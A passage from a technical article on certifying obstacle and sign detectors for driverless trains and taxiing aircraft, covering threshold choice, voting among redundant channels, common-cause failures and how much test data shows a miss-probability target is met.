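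The two reactions may even call for different detectors. Tagiew sketches curves for two hypothetical systems, A and B. To match A's safety in the collision with a car, B would have to make ten times as many needless stops. But B might be the better choice for sounding the horn at pedestrians, who can hear it from beyond the braking distance. He drew both curves by intuition, so they illustrate how to use the metric and are not evidence about real detectors.

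Tagiew rejects a yes-or-no miss rate for trains, on the grounds that an obstacle detected late is better than one never detected. The metric still yields a miss probability once engineers fix the distance at which a detection becomes too late:

$$q = 1 - \frac{X}{100}$$

For the freight train's tolerable miss probability of $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, $X$ must be 99.99988%. A median detection distance, where $X$ is 50%, is useful for comparing sensors, but 50% is far below what this target requires.

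### Fixing the miss limit first

When a safety case sets a tolerable miss probability, the threshold $\tau$ follows from a constrained choice:

$$\text{minimise } f(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(\tau) \le q_{\text{tolerable}}$$

Raising the threshold normally increases misses and reduces false alarms, so the best choice is the highest threshold that still meets the miss limit. Developers then compare the false-alarm rate at that threshold with the braking limit. In the invented example, the threshold is 0.4 and the detector raises $10^{-3}$ false alarms per hour, ten times that limit.

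Raising the threshold to 0.6 would exceed the tolerable hazard rate sixfold, so developers have to move the curve instead, with better training data, a sharper camera or a second sensor, or else change the system around the detector. A slower train stops in a shorter distance, so it needs to detect only closer obstacles, which are easier to tell from shadows. Tagiew also expects trains to have impact sensors. If the train stops and the sensors have registered no collision, that helps to show the alarm was false. This wouldn't prevent the stop, but it could shorten the delay.

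Another option is to use separate thresholds for the horn and the brakes. Suppose the train brakes at scores above 0.6 and sounds its horn at scores above 0.3. Both reactions then stay within their false-alarm limits. The horn stays silent for 5 in 100,000 obstacles, and another 55 in 100,000 trigger the horn but not the brakes. To stay within the limit of 10 in 100,000, the horn would have to clear the track in at least 50 of those 55 cases. That might be possible if nearly all the obstacles were alert adults, but the horn has no effect on objects such as fallen trees.

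Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues automate this kind of choice for a threshold on the detector's estimated uncertainty instead of its score. The user sets a limit on one type of error, and the program finds the threshold that minimises the other. However, the limit applies only to the share of the detector's correct detections that the threshold discards. If the detector finds 90% of objects and the threshold keeps 95% of those detections, recall is 85.5%. For a safety case, the limit has to cover all misses, including objects that the detector never reported. Developers should also measure the result on recordings that they didn't use to choose the threshold, because a threshold tuned to particular recordings tends to perform better on them than in service.

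Tagiew sets the priorities the other way round, with keeping the train moving as the primary goal and early detection as the secondary one. The track is clear almost all the time, so a system has far more opportunities for false alarms than for misses, and he considers avoiding false alarms the harder task. Because of its long braking distance, a train also often can't avoid a collision even if it detects the obstacle as soon as it comes into view. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) cites accident data in which human drivers could avoid only about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions.

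This is a good reason to treat the false-alarm limit as a real constraint, since nobody will run a train that keeps stopping. But it doesn't justify exceeding a miss limit that the safety case depends on. European rules also permit approval based on a comparison with human drivers. The order matters less in that case, because the miss limit may be much looser. But Tagiew and Balaji describe 711 driver reactions without counting missed obstacles or false horn signals, so their data can't supply either limit.

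### Minimising expected cost

Economists would put a price on both errors and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost per hour:

$$K(\tau) = \lambda\, q(\tau)\, C_{\text{miss}} + f(\tau)\, C_{\text{false}}$$

If a missed obstacle costs 10 million euros on average and a needless emergency stop costs 10,000 euros, the expected cost in the invented example is 11 euros per hour at a threshold of 0.4, 7 euros at 0.6 and 30 euros at 0.8. Of the five thresholds, 0.6 is the cheapest, although it exceeds the miss limit. If a missed obstacle cost 100 million euros instead, 0.4 would be the cheapest.

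The result depends on a cost that hardly anyone can justify precisely. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues start from a similar formula for total cost but control the numbers of errors instead, because the costs are hard to define and vary between applications. Minimising expected cost also permits any number of missed obstacles if the cost assigned to false alarms is high enough. A tolerable hazard rate is meant to prevent this.

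A fixed limit also implies how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid one missed obstacle. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 adds $9 \times 10^{-4}$ needless stops per hour and avoids $5 \times 10^{-7}$ missed obstacles per hour, which is 1,800 extra stops per miss avoided. Tagiew raises the same issue when he asks how much extra horn noise is justified to save one trespasser or one wild animal. Developers should calculate this ratio even when the limit is fixed, because a very high ratio suggests that the money would be better spent on fences or a better sensor. Comparing costs is also a sensible way to choose among thresholds that meet both limits.

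Some developers choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This choice also implies a trade-off between misses and false alarms, usually the wrong one. For the detector with 380 correct detections, 20 misses and 40 false detections, a higher threshold that discards 19 of the correct detections and 22 of the false ones would leave the F1 score at 0.927 but almost double the number of misses to 39.

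### False confirmations under a 6-of-12 rule

Pai's sign detector has two settings that affect false alarms, the score threshold and the number of detections needed to confirm a sign. Pai leaves false positives to future work, but the binomial formula that he uses for misses also applies to false confirmations. If the network reports a sign with probability $e$ in an image without one, and these errors are independent, then

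$$\Pr(\text{false confirmation}) = \sum_{i=6}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, e^i (1-e)^{12-i}$$

At $e = 0.1$, this gives a false-confirmation probability of $5.4 \times 10^{-4}$ for each window of 12 images. With one independent window per second, or 3,600 an hour, the system would raise about 1.9 false confirmations per hour of taxiing. At $e = 0.01$, it would raise about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, or one in over 300,000 hours. The rate falls this much for a tenfold reduction in $e$ because it is roughly proportional to $e^6$.

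The number of required detections matters just as much:

| Detections required | False confirmations per hour at $e$ = 0.1 | False confirmations per hour at $e$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 2,600 | 410 |
| 3 of 12 | 400 | 0.74 |
| 5 of 12 | 16 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 of 12 | 1.9 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 of 12 | 0.18 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The table assumes one window per second, which is a simplification. If the program checks the latest 12 images every time a new one arrives, the windows overlap and a false confirmation can begin at any image. The rule of six would then produce about 8 false confirmations per hour at $e = 0.1$ and $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour at $e = 0.01$, four to five times as many as in the table.

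The score threshold affects $e$ as well as recall. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall per image from 90% to 95% and $e$ from 0.01 to 0.03. With one window per second, false confirmations rise from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-3}$ per hour, a more than 600-fold increase. A developer who wants fewer misses should therefore also consider keeping the threshold and reducing the required number of detections to five, which multiplies false confirmations by only about 85.

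All of this assumes independence, which is no more plausible for false detections than for misses. If the network mistakes a round red advertisement for a no-entry sign, it will probably do so for as long as the advertisement is in view. The beta-binomial model can describe this too, with $e$ as the average over all windows and a correlation between the false detections within each window:

| Correlation within a window | False confirmations per hour at $e$ = 0.1 | False confirmations per hour at $e$ = 0.01 |
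|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1 | 70 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 360 | 36 |

At $e = 0.01$, a correlation of 0.1 raises the rate of false confirmations from one in 300,000 hours to more than two an hour. Correlation increases the better detector's rate by a larger factor because that low rate depended almost entirely on independence.

A single look-alike can have the same effect while barely changing the average. Suppose the aircraft passes one misleading advertisement per hour and the network reports a sign in all 12 images of it. This adds 12 false detections to 36,000 images, or 0.0003 to $e$, but causes one false confirmation every hour. On a fixed route, the false alert would also come at the same place every time, and crews learn to ignore such alerts.

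Even if errors can depend on each other in any way, the counting argument used for misses limits the probability of a false confirmation to $12e/6 = 2e$ per window. For this bound to guarantee Tagiew's braking limit of $10^{-4}$ per hour, $e$ would have to be below $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$. If errors were independent, an $e$ of 0.018 would be enough. Developers can't tell from single images where between these values their detector's $e$ has to be. They have to replay long stretches of ordinary operation through the confirmation rule, count the false confirmations per hour, and record where each one happened.

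## Combining detectors when one is not good enough

The driverless freight train must miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000. Gleirscher and colleagues surveyed published failure rates in 2023 and concluded that neural networks and conventional image-processing programs both missed at least 2% of obstacles, about 17,000 times the allowed rate. A better score threshold can't close a gap that large. Designers therefore combine several channels, each with its own sensor and software, in the hope that one will detect an obstacle that another misses.

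If the channels fail independently, their miss probabilities multiply, so five channels that each miss 4% of obstacles would meet the freight train's target. Most of the difficulty is in the independence assumption.

### Voting rules

A voting rule sets how many channels must report an object before the system reacts. If at least $k$ of $n$ independent channels must report it, and each misses it with probability $p$, then

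$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} (1-p)^i\, p^{\,n-i}$$

For false alarms, timing matters too, because two channels only agree on a false alarm if theirs overlap. If each channel raises $f$ false alarms per hour and each lasts $\tau$ hours, two channels overlap about $2f^2\tau$ times per hour. The table assumes a miss probability of 4%, one false alarm per channel every 100 hours, and a duration of one second:

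| Channels that must report | Probability of a miss | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 4% | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.16% | 0.02 |
| Both of two | 7.8% | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Any of three | 0.0064% | 0.03 |
| Two of three | 0.47% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All three | 11.5% | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single channel. But it misses three times as many objects as a two-channel system that reacts when either channel detects something, even though it uses one more channel. When misses are the problem, designers usually let any channel trigger the reaction.

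The notation for these rules is easy to misread. Gleirscher and colleagues call their two-channel module "2oo2" (two out of two) because both channels must agree that the track is clear before the system accepts that it is, so either channel alone can report an obstacle. Elsewhere, "2oo2" often means that both channels must report an obstacle.

### The freight-train design

One channel of each module uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing, though Gleirscher and colleagues would also accept two differently trained networks. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and don't communicate with each other. A component called the voter compares their results. It reports an obstacle if either channel does, and passes on the shorter distance if both do. If the channels disagree for long, the voter also signals an error.

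Gleirscher and colleagues calculate the module's miss probability with a continuous-time Markov chain, which models a system that moves at random between a fixed set of states at given rates. Each processing cycle starts with an obstacle or a degraded image, such as one taken in dense fog. Both channels capture the image, interpret it and send their results to the voter. Each of these steps can fail with some probability, and so can the voter. A cycle is hazardous if no error flag is raised and the channels either contradict each other or agree while the module's output is wrong. A program then adds up the probabilities of all paths to such an outcome. The channels' miss probabilities remain variables, so engineers can insert measured values later.

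If each channel has a miss probability of 0.04, the model gives a module miss probability of 0.0016. This is the product of the two channel probabilities, because voter and sensor faults add almost nothing. At two encounters a day, the result is $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ misses per hour, not the paper's $6 \times 10^{-5}$. A later report by Peleska and colleagues, which shares two of the paper's three authors, gives the correct value. The printed figure would fit a module miss probability of about 0.0008, half the product. That could happen if half the inputs in the model were degraded images that the sensors flagged, but this is a guess.

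Either figure is far above the target of $10^{-7}$ per hour, so the full design has three modules and a second voter, which brakes the train as soon as the modules no longer agree that the track is clear. The three must all miss the obstacle for the train to carry on:

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 = 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This result uses only cameras and is almost 300 times better than the target. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system is already certifiable for slow freight trains.

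Peleska and colleagues treat each encounter as one processing cycle. They assume 0.05 faults *per cycle* for the neural network, at ten cycles per second, but their formula multiplies the module's value by encounters per hour. This simplification is cautious, provided that the assumed miss probability already applies at the distance where the train can still stop. Any channel can stop the train in any cycle, so additional images can only reduce the number of missed encounters.

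The independence assumption isn't cautious. The formula applies it twice, between the two channels of a module and between the three modules, which in effect raises 0.04 to the sixth power.

### Do different pixels mean different misses?

Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking whether the channels are independent. They argue that once the hardware is separate and the sensors flag bad weather, the channels can only fail together if they evaluate images in a similar way. Their check uses an explanation method by Sun and colleagues that finds the pixels essential to a classification result. Both channels process the same test images in the same order, and each produces a map of its essential pixels for every image. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two variables are related, then compares the two series of maps. If it finds a dependence, developers retrain the network or change its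 structure. If it doesn't, Gleirscher and colleagues infer that the channels' misses are independent and multiply their probabilities.

Two channels can fail together even if their essential pixels are different. For example, the network might recognise a person by the head and shoulders, and the conventional program by the legs. At dusk, both channels may miss a person in dark clothes because poor contrast affects all the pixels.

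The test can also reject a good pair of channels. Any competent detector relies on pixels where the obstacle is. If the obstacle is on the left in one image and on the right in the next, both maps shift with it, so they are statistically dependent even if the two channels' misses are independent. Developers would at least have to compare the maps relative to the obstacle's position. Moreover, at a miss rate of 4%, about 96% of the maps come from successful detections, which reveal little about misses.

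It would be more direct to apply the test to the misses themselves. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, did this for the errors of image classifiers, and the test rejected independence for every pair of networks in their main comparison. For two channels with the same miss probability $p$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their misses, the probability that both miss is

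$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

If two independent channels each miss an obstacle with probability $p = 0.04$, both would miss about 16 of 10,000 obstacles. If developers count 100 joint misses instead, the correlation between the channels' misses is about 0.22, and they can't multiply the two miss rates to get the joint miss rate.

Proving independence is much harder than refuting it. Gottschalk and colleagues show that demonstrating a low enough correlation between two channels takes about as much data as testing the whole system. For a two-channel system with the freight train's target, their formula requires over two million obstacles at 95% confidence. A chi-squared test on a smaller sample may fail to detect a weak dependence, which can still be enough to make the system miss its target.

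### What a small common cause does

A common-cause failure is a failure of several channels at once for a shared reason. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience with the Large Hadron Collider, lists things that two supposedly redundant barriers may share, from a power supply or a software process to a maintenance procedure. If $q_{cc}$ is the probability that a shared cause defeats both, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their remaining independent failure probabilities, then

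$$q = q_{cc} + (1 - q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$$

When $q_1$ and $q_2$ are small, their product is tiny, and even a small $q_{cc}$ dominates the sum.

The same reasoning applies to the three modules. Let $m = 0.0016$ be the miss probability of one module, and let $\beta$ be the share of its misses that all three modules have in common. Then

$$\text{hazard rate} \approx \lambda \left[\, \beta m + \big((1-\beta)\,m\big)^3 \right]$$

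| Share of module misses common to all three | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times lower |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times higher |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 130 times higher |
| 100% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 times higher |

If only one module miss in 100 is shared, the design fails its target by a factor of 13. The shared fraction of misses has to stay below about 0.075%, or one in 1,300. A fourth or fifth module built the same way wouldn't help, because it would miss the shared obstacles too.

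Dependence within a module matters less. If the modules were independent, each could miss about 1% of obstacles, which would allow a correlation of about 0.23 between its two channels. Designers who can add only one extra kind of sensor should therefore probably use it to make the modules different, for example by giving one module a lidar or radar instead of a camera.

Gleirscher and colleagues do consider one common cause of failure, weather that spoils the images from all cameras. They expect the sensors to detect dense fog from successive images without discernible shapes, and snow or sandstorms from white noise, so that at least one channel raises an error and stops the train. This may well work in dense fog. In light fog, though, a person 400 metres away disappears while the nearby track and signals remain visible. The images still contain discernible shapes, so no channel would raise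 an error.

Channels can also fail together without any single event that defeats them all. Suppose that each module misses 0.06% of obstacles in 99% of encounters and 10% in the remaining 1%, when the sun is low. The average miss rate is still 0.0016. Even if the modules fail independently *within* each condition, the low-sun encounters alone give a joint miss probability of $0.01 \times 0.1^3 = 10^{-5}$ and a hazard rate of $8 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, eight times the target. Multiplying the average miss rates underestimates the hazard rate, as it did for the detector and its barriers in fog.

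An ordinary fault tree can lead to this mistake because it assumes that its basic causes are independent. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) instead proposes a network of causes and effects, in which a condition such as traffic density or occlusion can influence other conditions as well as the sensors. If developers set separate validation targets for each channel, Betschinske and colleagues require them to verify independence or include the dependence in their statistical model.

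*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using different types of sensor can reduce shared weaknesses but not eliminate them. Low sun blinds a camera and leaves a radar unit unaffected, but a person behind a bush may be hidden from both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds faults that arise between the sensors and the program that merges their data, such as frozen images or delays. If data from several sensors passes through the same faulty software, the physical differences between the sensors offer no protection against that software's faults.

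Published estimates can be very sensitive to failures that subsystems share. In a road-vehicle example, *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) squares the failure probability of two separate sensing subsystems to get $4 \times 10^{-10}$, which it describes as 50,000 times better than a human driver. If the subsystems shared 1% of their failures, the system would be only about 100 times better than a human driver.

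### How often detectors miss the same objects

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The first three columns of percentages are calculated from their counts. The last column is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss an object if their misses were independent.

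| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 metres | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 metres | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Beyond 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

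In every row, the two detectors miss the same objects more often than they would by chance. Distance explains part of the overlap, since distant objects are hard for both to detect, but the detectors still share more misses than chance among objects at similar distances. Within 10 metres, the camera missed 19% of all objects but a third of those the lidar missed. For the freight train's three modules, the shared part must stay below 0.075%.

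These miss rates don't apply directly to encounters. Each object counts once per image, and many are far away or partly hidden. A detection counted only if its IoU with the labelled box, seen from above, was more than 0.3, so a camera that detected a pedestrian but got her distance wrong could count as missing her. Cao and colleagues also found that fewer objects were missed by both sensors when either detector was better. But they didn't analyse weather or lighting, so the effect of fog or darkness on both sensors remains unknown.

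How much another sensor helps depends on the object. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. Radar, in contrast, does worse on smaller objects. According to *TransCAR* (2023), the radars in the nuScenes training set missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians, partly because of their narrow vertical field of view and wide beams. Even if its misses were independent of another channel's, a radar channel that missed 78% of pedestrians would find only 22% of the pedestrians the other channel missed.

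Using several networks on the same kind of image seems to help even less. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71, and changing the architecture or starting weights made practically no difference. Training them on separate images reduced the correlation to about 0.58. In a freight-train module, a correlation of 0.58 between channels that each miss 4% would raise the module's miss probability from 0.16% to 2.4%. The design would then fail its target by a factor of 11, even if the three modules were independent.

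Five separately trained networks were each wrong on about 9% of letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong together on about six letters in a million, but they were all wrong on 4%. When each of five networks instead saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the correlation fell to 0.24, but all five were still wrong on 3% of digits, over 30 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Training networks specifically to make different errors reduced the correlation further but led to more errors overall.

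Recognizing letters and digits is very different from detecting obstacles on a track, and Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. A conventional program may also differ more from a neural network than two networks do from each other. But the measured correlations are in the tenths, so a safety case can't simply assume a shared part of less than one in a thousand.

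### The price in false alarms

In the freight-train design, any of six channels can stop the train. If each raises $f$ false alarms per hour, the train makes $6f$ needless stops per hour, or slightly fewer if some false alarms coincide. To stay within Tagiew's braking limit of $10^{-4}$ per hour, each channel may raise only one false alarm in 60,000 hours, or about two billion images at ten images a second.

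The Markov model can't show whether the design achieves this, because every cycle in it starts with an obstacle or a degraded image. Peleska and colleagues plan to estimate false positives, but they treat them as a matter of availability rather than safety.

Requiring two of the three modules to agree would remove most false alarms, but it would raise the hazard rate to $6 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, six times the target, even if their misses were fully independent. If each module missed 2% of obstacles instead of 4%, the same rule would give $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and meet the target, so better individual modules would allow a voting rule with fewer false alarms.

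Designers could also keep the original rule and raise the score thresholds. If all six channels were independent, each could miss 10% of obstacles and the system would still meet its target, which leaves plenty of room to reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold mostly discards faint, distant or half-hidden objects, which are hard for every channel to detect, so the channels are likely to miss more of the same obstacles. It is safer to slow the train when one module reports an obstacle and make an emergency stop when a second module also reports it. The train needs less distance to stop at the lower speed, so the second module has more time to confirm the obstacle. The system would still need a rule that eventually stops the train when only one module ever detects the obstacle.

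## How much test data shows that a target is met

Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000. Finding all 5,000 signs in a test is weak evidence that it meets this target, because a detector with twice the allowed miss probability would do the same 14% of the time. Developers need to know how many signs a test must include before luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the result.

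### The zero-failure rule

A confidence bound is the limit that test data place on the true failure probability at a stated confidence level. The simplest case is a test without any misses. If a system misses each encounter with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets through $n$ encounters without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. To show with confidence $C$ that the miss probability is below $p$, this chance must be no greater than $1-C$:

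$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small $p$, the denominator is almost exactly $-p$. At 95% confidence the numerator is $-3.0$, so the test needs about $3/p$ encounters. At 99% it needs $4.6/p$, and at 99.9% it needs $6.9/p$.

Showing that Pai's target of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per sign is met therefore takes about 15,000 encounters without a miss. The encounters must be independent and representative of the operational design domain. Driving past the same 50 signs 300 times gives 15,000 encounters, but provides little evidence about the signs at other airports.

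Betschinske and colleagues derive the same rule for rates from ISO 21448. If $A$ is the highest acceptable rate, the test has to run for

$$T = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{A}$$

without a hazardous event. For the freight train's $10^{-7}$ per hour, this is 30 million hours at 95% confidence. At 5,000 hours a year each, 1,000 trains would need six years, with the same software throughout.

A lower confidence level shortens the test, and ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe one. Its braking example, with a limit of one unintended braking in 10 million kilometres, uses 67%, which requires a test of 11 million kilometres, compared with 30 million at 95% and 46 million at 99%. Betschinske and colleagues put the ratio of the distances at 99% and 67% at 4.6, but the formula gives 4.2. They warn that lowering the level without a good reason could look like negligence.

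*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true failure rate were higher than the bound, a test without failures would happen at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the target. Suppose developers test 100 detectors, of which 10 are practically perfect and 90 have failure rates just above the bound. All 10 good detectors pass, but so do four or five of the others, so almost a third of the detectors that pass don't meet the target.

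### Tests with some misses

The zero-failure test also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a miss probability of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ is four times better than Pai's target, but it has only a 47% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a miss. Even a detector ten times better than the target fails the test about one time in four.

Developers can allow some misses if they lengthen the test. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the miss probability $p_U$ at which a result as good as the observed one, with $k$ or fewer misses in $n$ encounters, would have a probability of only $1-C$:

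$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 1-C$$

With $k = 0$, this is the zero-failure rule. For Pai's target at 95% confidence, it gives:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if twice as good as the target | Chance of passing if four times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 46% | 87% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 57% | 95% |
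| 10 | 84,800 | 77% | 99.6% |

A detector exactly at the limit passes each of these tests 5% of the time, so the public is equally well protected in every row. Longer tests reduce the developer's risk of having a good detector rejected. A developer who expects to beat the target by only a small margin has to plan for a much longer test.

Developers have to choose the row before they start testing. If they begin with the zero-failure test, see one miss and then continue to 23,700 encounters, a detector at the limit has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test. If developers retrain the detector after a miss, they have to restart the count from zero.

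Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let developers check the results as they arrive. After each encounter, developers compare how likely the results so far would be at two miss probabilities, for example $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$. With a 5% risk of passing the worse detector and a 10% risk of failing the better one, a detector passes after 19,300 encounters without a miss or 28,500 with one, and each further miss adds 9,200. It fails if it has two misses in the first 3,500 encounters or three in the first 12,700. A detector with a miss probability of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ needs about 29,000 encounters on average, whereas a fixed-length test that it would pass about as often takes 46,000.

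The guarantee holds only if neither miss probability exceeds the target. Betschinske and colleagues found that a published proposal for driver assistance breaks this condition because it sets the acceptable rate to the lower of the two. Systems that are worse than acceptable can therefore pass too often.

### Testing images instead of encounters

Pai does calculate a sample size, but for images. His network may miss at most 10% of the test images, and he wants to be sure that its true miss rate doesn't exceed 12.4%. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 differs from the true mean by more than $\varepsilon$:

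$$\Pr(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| > \varepsilon) \le \delta = 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Pai sets $\varepsilon$ to half of the difference, 0.012, as a safety margin. With $\delta = 0.001$, he needs 26,393 independent images. Using the full difference of 0.024 would have required a quarter as many.

Hoeffding's inequality is expensive because it holds for any distribution of the values, including the worst case of a 50% miss rate, when the measured rate fluctuates most. Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial distribution as a cheaper option. It uses the actual variance:

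$$n \ge \frac{z^2\,p\,(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to $\delta$. At a miss rate of 0.1, this gives about 6,000 images if developers only want to rule out a true rate that is too high ($z = 3.09$), and about 6,800 if they want to limit the error in both directions ($z = 3.29$).

The approximation is good with 600 misses in the sample but poor with only a few. Salay and colleagues used it for the three misses in their 67 crowded frames and got an upper limit of 11.0% at 99% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound at the same confidence is 14.2%. Using 14.2% instead of 11.0% as the miss rate raises the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames from 0.2% to almost 2%.

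Both of Pai's options require independent images, and the 12 images of one approach are not independent. The usual correction divides the number of images by a factor that depends on the correlation $\rho$ between them. With $m$ images per encounter, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho}$$

With 12 images per approach and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is $1 + 11 \times 0.3 = 4.3$. Developers would then need 26,000 to 29,000 images instead of 6,000 to 6,800, from about 2,100 to 2,400 approaches. This correction is strictly valid only with the normal approximation, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the variance. To keep Hoeffding's guarantee however strongly the images within an approach depend on each other, developers would have to treat each approach's miss rate as a single value and collect 26,393 approaches.

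Public driving datasets contain far fewer independent recordings than frames. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a lidar detector keeps its share of wrong detections within a limit under changed conditions, such as rain. When they counted frames, KITTI and nuScenes were large enough to show that the detector exceeded some limits. When they counted recorded sequences instead, neither dataset was large enough to show that the detector met any target limit. The nuScenes validation data, for example, contain 6,019 frames from 150 scenes. Suppose a detector made no dangerous errors in any of them. Treating the frames as independent, the zero-failure rule would give an upper bound of 0.05% per frame, but the 150 scenes only support an upper bound of 2% per scene.

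*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) handles this dependence by resampling whole scenes. It draws 150 scenes at random, with replacement, from the original 150, keeps every frame of each and recalculates the result, 2,000 times in all. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval without a formula for the correlation. But if the original scenes contain no misses, the resamples contain none either and the interval has zero width, so developers still need the zero-failure rule for very rare misses.

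### The cheap test and the costly one

Testing Pai's requirement per image takes 6,000 to 26,000 images, or roughly 500 to 2,200 approaches if the images within each approach are independent. Testing it per sign takes 15,000 approaches, or 180,000 images. The per-image test needs less data because it relies on a model to convert the miss rate per image into a miss probability per sign.

A correlation of 0.3 raises the required recall per image from 90% to 99.94%, and developers could test that stricter requirement instead. If the beta-binomial model with this correlation is right, about 1,000 approaches with no misses in any image are enough for 95% confidence, which is still only a fifteenth of the number the direct test needs.

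The model may be wrong, though. Suppose the network never recognises one sign in 1,000 and finds all others in every image. It misses five times as many signs as the target allows, but has a 36% chance of completing the 1,000 approaches without a miss. Developers can't detect this problem from a test without misses, because such a test also contains no data from which to estimate the correlation. The same network would practically never pass the direct test with 15,000 signs. The direct test requires only that the encounters be independent of each other and representative, so it doesn't need a model of what happens within an encounter.

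### Starting with prior confidence

Bayesian statistics treats the miss probability as uncertain. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what they believe before the test, and updates it with the results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the system meets its target, which is what most people want to learn from a test.

The choice of prior can greatly change the length of the test. For Pai's target, a uniform prior, which treats all miss probabilities as equally likely, again requires about 15,000 encounters. Jeffreys' prior, which many statisticians consider uninformative, requires only 9,600 because it puts more weight on values near zero. No evidence justifies the shorter test. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted way to include other knowledge. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep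 Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) warns that both priors can lead to dangerous optimism when failures are rare or absent.

They propose conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor only has to make a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the miss probability is at most $5 \times 10^{-5}$." Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the miss probability $q$ is at most $\epsilon$, and let $b$ be the target. After $n$ encounters without a miss, the worst prior places the share $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, so

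$$\Pr(q \le b) \ge \frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

For $b = 2 \times 10^{-4}$ and $\epsilon = 5 \times 10^{-5}$, a final confidence of 95% requires:

| Prior confidence that the detector is at least four times better than the target | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19,600 |
| 80% | 10,400 |
| 90% | 5,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

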